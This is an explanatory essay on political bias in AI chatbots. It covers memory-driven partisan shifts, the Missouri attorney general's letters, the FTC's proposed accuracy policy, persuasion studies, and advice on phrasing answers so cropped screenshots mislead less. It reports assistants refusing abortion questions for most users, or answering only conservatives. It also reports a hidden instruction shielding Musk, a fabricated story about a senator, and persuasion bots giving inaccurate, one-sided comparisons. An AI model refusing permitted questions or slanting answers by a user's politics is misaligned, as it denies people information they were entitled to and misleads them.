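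Asking twice in each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Suppose two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, while an answer with memory and one without differ by 0.6. Only the extra 0.1 comes from memory, which is roughly the size of the effect they found. Memory also moved answers toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

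The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, because *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports no substantial differences in sources or tone. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The analysis is preliminary and relies on AI judges, so the exact numbers may change.

Individual answers differed far more than the averages. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such an endorsement, so a genuine screenshot of the Michigan answer would badly misrepresent the other 574.

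On some subjects, the user's politics affect whether an assistant answers. Timoneda tested this with questions about abortion in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). GPT engaged with every user and mirrored their views, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. A liberal could therefore post Claude's refusal as proof of censorship without knowing that some conservatives got an answer.

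### Judging a screenshot

Before drawing a conclusion from a screenshot, a reader should try to find out seven things.

1. **The full prompt.** A request to "dig up some dirt" on a politician will produce dirt. A request for a ranking will put somebody last.
2. **Earlier turns.** Claude's advice to vote for Karen Bass looks like its own preference without the user's earlier messages about her politics, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes. The Brookings researchers repeated "Make sure you answer with one of the options above" up to five times when a chatbot refused to choose, and most gave in after one or two reminders. A cropped image would hide the refusals.
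3. **The model and version.** "Grok" or "ChatGPT" isn't specific enough. Even a version name may not settle it, because companies make many updates silently, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out.
4. **The date.** An answer from before an event can't be faulted for leaving it out.
5. **The settings.** These include whether search and memory were on. In February 2026, between two rounds of a study, Google's AI began giving only links in reply to election queries in incognito mode, where it had previously written summaries, according to CyberScoop.
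6. **The sources.** The reader should open the links and check that they support the text. The links in Gemma's false story about Senator Marsha Blackburn did not.
7. **Repeated runs.** Someone should ask the same question again in new conversations, with memory off, and count how often the disputed feature appears.

Asking an assistant the same question many times gives much stronger evidence of how it usually answers than a single screenshot does. If an assistant leaves out an important vote in the only answer anyone has seen, then by the usual 95% standard it might leave the vote out of anywhere from 5% to 100% of its answers. If it leaves the vote out 20 times in 20, the true rate is probably at least 86%, because an assistant with a rate of 86% would omit the vote 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time. This estimate assumes that the tester reports every run. If someone asks 20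 times and posts only the worst answer, people who see the post don't learn what the other 19 answers showed.

The tester also needs a comparison to support a charge of partisan bias. In the Platner case, the tester would choose several Democrats and Republicans with equally recent and serious stories, ask about each of them 20 times, and count the answers that describe what the person did. This would take an afternoon, so it is reasonable to expect it of a news organization that plans to accuse three companies of bias.

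An answer that nobody can reproduce may still be real, because the assistant may have changed since then. A link to the shared conversation is better evidence than an image because it is harder to crop or fake, though it may not show what the assistant remembered about the user.

### The Missouri letters

In July 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent formal demand letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His evidence was their chatbots' answers to one prompt asking them to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In a press release quoted by Brown (2025) in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, Bailey called the answers "deeply misleading". He complained that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had ranked Trump last although Trump had moved the U.S. embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and signed the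 Abraham Accords. The passage doesn't list Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that ranked Trump last, though Microsoft also got a letter.

Bailey argued that the companies might be breaking Missouri's consumer-protection law by advertising their chatbots as neutral while distorting the facts. He demanded documents on any "prohibiting, delisting, down-ranking, suppressing" of inputs to produce a curated answer. That could cover nearly everything about how a company trains a model, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. (Platformer's author discloses a partner who works at Anthropic, which didn't receive a letter.)

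The prompt is poor evidence for Bailey's claim. Any ranking of five presidents has to put one last, and the order depends on how much weight someone gives to policy toward Israel, hate crimes at home or a president's own remarks. Bailey called this a "straightforward historical question", but Brown replied that no ranking of the best president on any subject is objectively correct. Trump's position in a list doesn't show whether an answer left out the embassy move or the accords. Such an omission would be a better reason to complain, because both are recorded actions that a reader might consider relevant.

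The legal objections are mostly about free speech. Brown argues that the First Amendment restricts governments and doesn't require private companies to be neutral about politicians. Bailey also hinted that companies might lose the protection of Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. Brown considers this irrelevant. A company can be liable for an unlawful answer its own chatbot writes, but an unflattering opinion of a president isn't unlawful.

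Platformer consulted two First Amendment experts, who pointed to *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 Supreme Court decision. A New York official had pressed insurance companies to stop serving the National Rifle Association, and the court held that officials may not use such pressure to punish speech. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that Bailey likewise couldn't use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how chatbots rank Trump. Bailey himself had helped lead *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit that accused the federal government of putting this kind of pressure on social networks. The court dismissed it because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had harmed them.

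A weak legal case can still put pressure on companies. Evelyn Douek of Stanford told Platformer that the formal rule matters little if companies prefer to appease the officials who threaten them. Demands for documents can also turn up embarrassing emails. The New Republic's account a year later mentions no lawsuit or settlement resulting from the letters, and by then Bailey had left office.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

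The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main U.S. consumer-protection agency, took up a similar theory on 1 July 2026. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its system's output "contrary to consumers' reasonable expectations". The argument rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC would apply this even to a company trying to comply with a state law, and it gives Colorado's AI Act as an example.

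A company could avoid the charge by making "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model". The law firm Reed Smith explains that such disclosures would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous. Under this approach, it might be acceptable for a chatbot to promote conservative or progressive views, but only if it did so openly.

The proposal goes further than the federal purchasing rules because it would cover assistants the public uses. It grew out of an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). The commissioners approved the nine-page document 2–0, PPC Land reported.

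The FTC's theory depends on what a company intended. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the FTC's target as companies that distort outputs to serve undisclosed objectives. If an assistant omits a senator's votes because its search found only her campaign site, its developer probably hasn't distorted the answer in this way. Screenshots could prompt an investigation, but proof of intent would have to come from internal instructions, training records or employees.

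Critics object that the government would end up deciding which political answers are accurate. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Their organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, added a technical objection in a joint comment to the FTC, which explains that a language model is, strictly speaking, accurate when it matches the patterns of the text it learned from, and these can differ from the facts (EFF, 2026). This is a good reason not to treat accuracy as a simple engineering target, but it is less persuasive for a claim about a roll call, which is true or false however the model works.

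In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) complains that the FTC doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. He cites a Supreme Court decision that gave video games full First Amendment protection, and argues that chatbots deserve the same. But the Constitution doesn't protect false advertising, so the FTC would have a stronger case against a company that promised neutrality and secretly instructed its model to protect a politician.

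Grok's former instruction about Musk and misinformation looks like an example of such conduct. Yet The New Republic found that the FTC mentions xAI only in a footnote, which quotes the company's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". To illustrate how a company might be tempted to distort answers for ideological reasons, the FTC cited a Fox News story about one Anthropic employee's 2023 paper. These examples give critics a reason to expect selective enforcement, though the FTC hasn't yet brought cases under the policy that would confirm it.

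The public could comment until 31 July, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to the law firm BCLP. As with the Missouri letters, the more immediate effect may be that companies soften answers about politicians to stay out of trouble.

### What the persuasion experiments tested

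The New Republic warns that chatbots' political lean could swing elections. People who make this argument can cite two studies published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025. Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that one of the studies found a short conversation with a trained chatbot to be about four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent U.S. presidential elections.

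The *Nature* study covered national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Smithsonian Magazine reports that about 2,300 people in the American part rated their support for Trump or Harris on a 100-point scale and explained their preference in writing. The researchers gave these explanations to a chatbot and, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, randomly assigned each person to a bot that supported either their candidate or the opponent. About one in ten voters in Canada and Poland said the conversation had moved them to support the bot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

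The *Science* study tested conversations on more than 700 political topics with nearly 77,000 British voters. Researchers on the two studies suspected that the chatbots persuaded people by citing so much evidence. In one trial, they told the bots not to use facts, and persuasiveness fell by about half. The bots' claims weren't always correct, and in the *Nature* study, bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, though an AI tool did the fact-checking.

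In both studies, the researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade. An assistant that answers a question about a senator's views normally has no such instruction, so the results don't show that an ordinary summary changes votes, or that the small slants found in the Princeton audit would. Participants knew that the bot was trying to persuade them, as Gizmodo notes, which may have made them more resistant than someone who trusts an assistant to be neutral. But the researchers had recruited them to have the conversation, and Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher who wasn't involved, expects that campaigns will struggle to get voters to talk to such bots at all.

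In one exchange, a bot trying to persuade a Trump supporter that Harris was more trustworthy listed things she had done in California and mentioned that the Trump Organization had been fined $1.6 million for tax fraud. The fine was real, but it was imposed on Trump's company, not on him, and the bot compared it with only the good parts of Harris's record. The supporter wrote that Harris was "starting to look really trustworthy". An assistant writing a summary could create the same contrast without being told to persuade, by leaving out half of each record. These experiments didn't measure how much that would matter.

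### Writing answers that are hard to misquote

An assistant can't stop people from cropping its answers, but it can make a cropped sentence less misleading. Consider this summary of the dispute over Roy Cooper's record:

> Critics accuse Cooper of being soft on crime. He released thousands of prisoners early. His campaign rejects this. He fought the releases in court.

An opponent could post only the second sentence and a supporter only the fourth. Each would look like ChatGPT's own finding, because the attribution is in the sentence before. A safer version keeps the source and the claim together:

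> Cooper's administration agreed in a 2021 settlement to the early release or transition of 3,500 prisoners. Critics cite the settlement when they call him soft on crime. Cooper's campaign says he fought the releases in court.

Either sentence can now stand alone, because each names Cooper instead of using "he" and makes clear who made which claim. The first also gives the year and describes what his administration did.

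The safer version has 35 words, nearly 50% more than the original's 24. At that rate, a 150-word answer would grow to about 220 words. In a search summary limited to two sentences, the extra words could leave no room for another important fact. Repeating "according to" too often also makes an answer tiring to read, and a reader who gives up halfway may miss the main point.

An assistant should therefore add context to the sentences that could do the most damage on their own, such as accusations, praise and verdicts. A vote given with its date needs no more context. Bullet points need particular care because each one looks complete. ChatGPT's bullet on Platner would have been fairer to everyone if it had included a few words on what the posts said, along with the fact that Republicans were using them.

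Rankings are the easiest answers to misuse. If a user asks the assistant to rank presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, it can list each president's relevant actions and ask which matter most to the user. If the user insists on a ranking, the assistant should state the criterion in the same sentence as the result.

The 2024 study's lead author, Sarah Cen, recommends a similar approach to political questions in general. She told Kulp that an assistant might do better to start with a fairly generic answer and add detail as the conversation continues, even if this slows the user down. Different users would then get more similar first answers, which would make a screenshot of a first answer easier to check. But the more specific answers would come later in the conversation, where a cropped screenshot leaves out more of the user's earlier requests.
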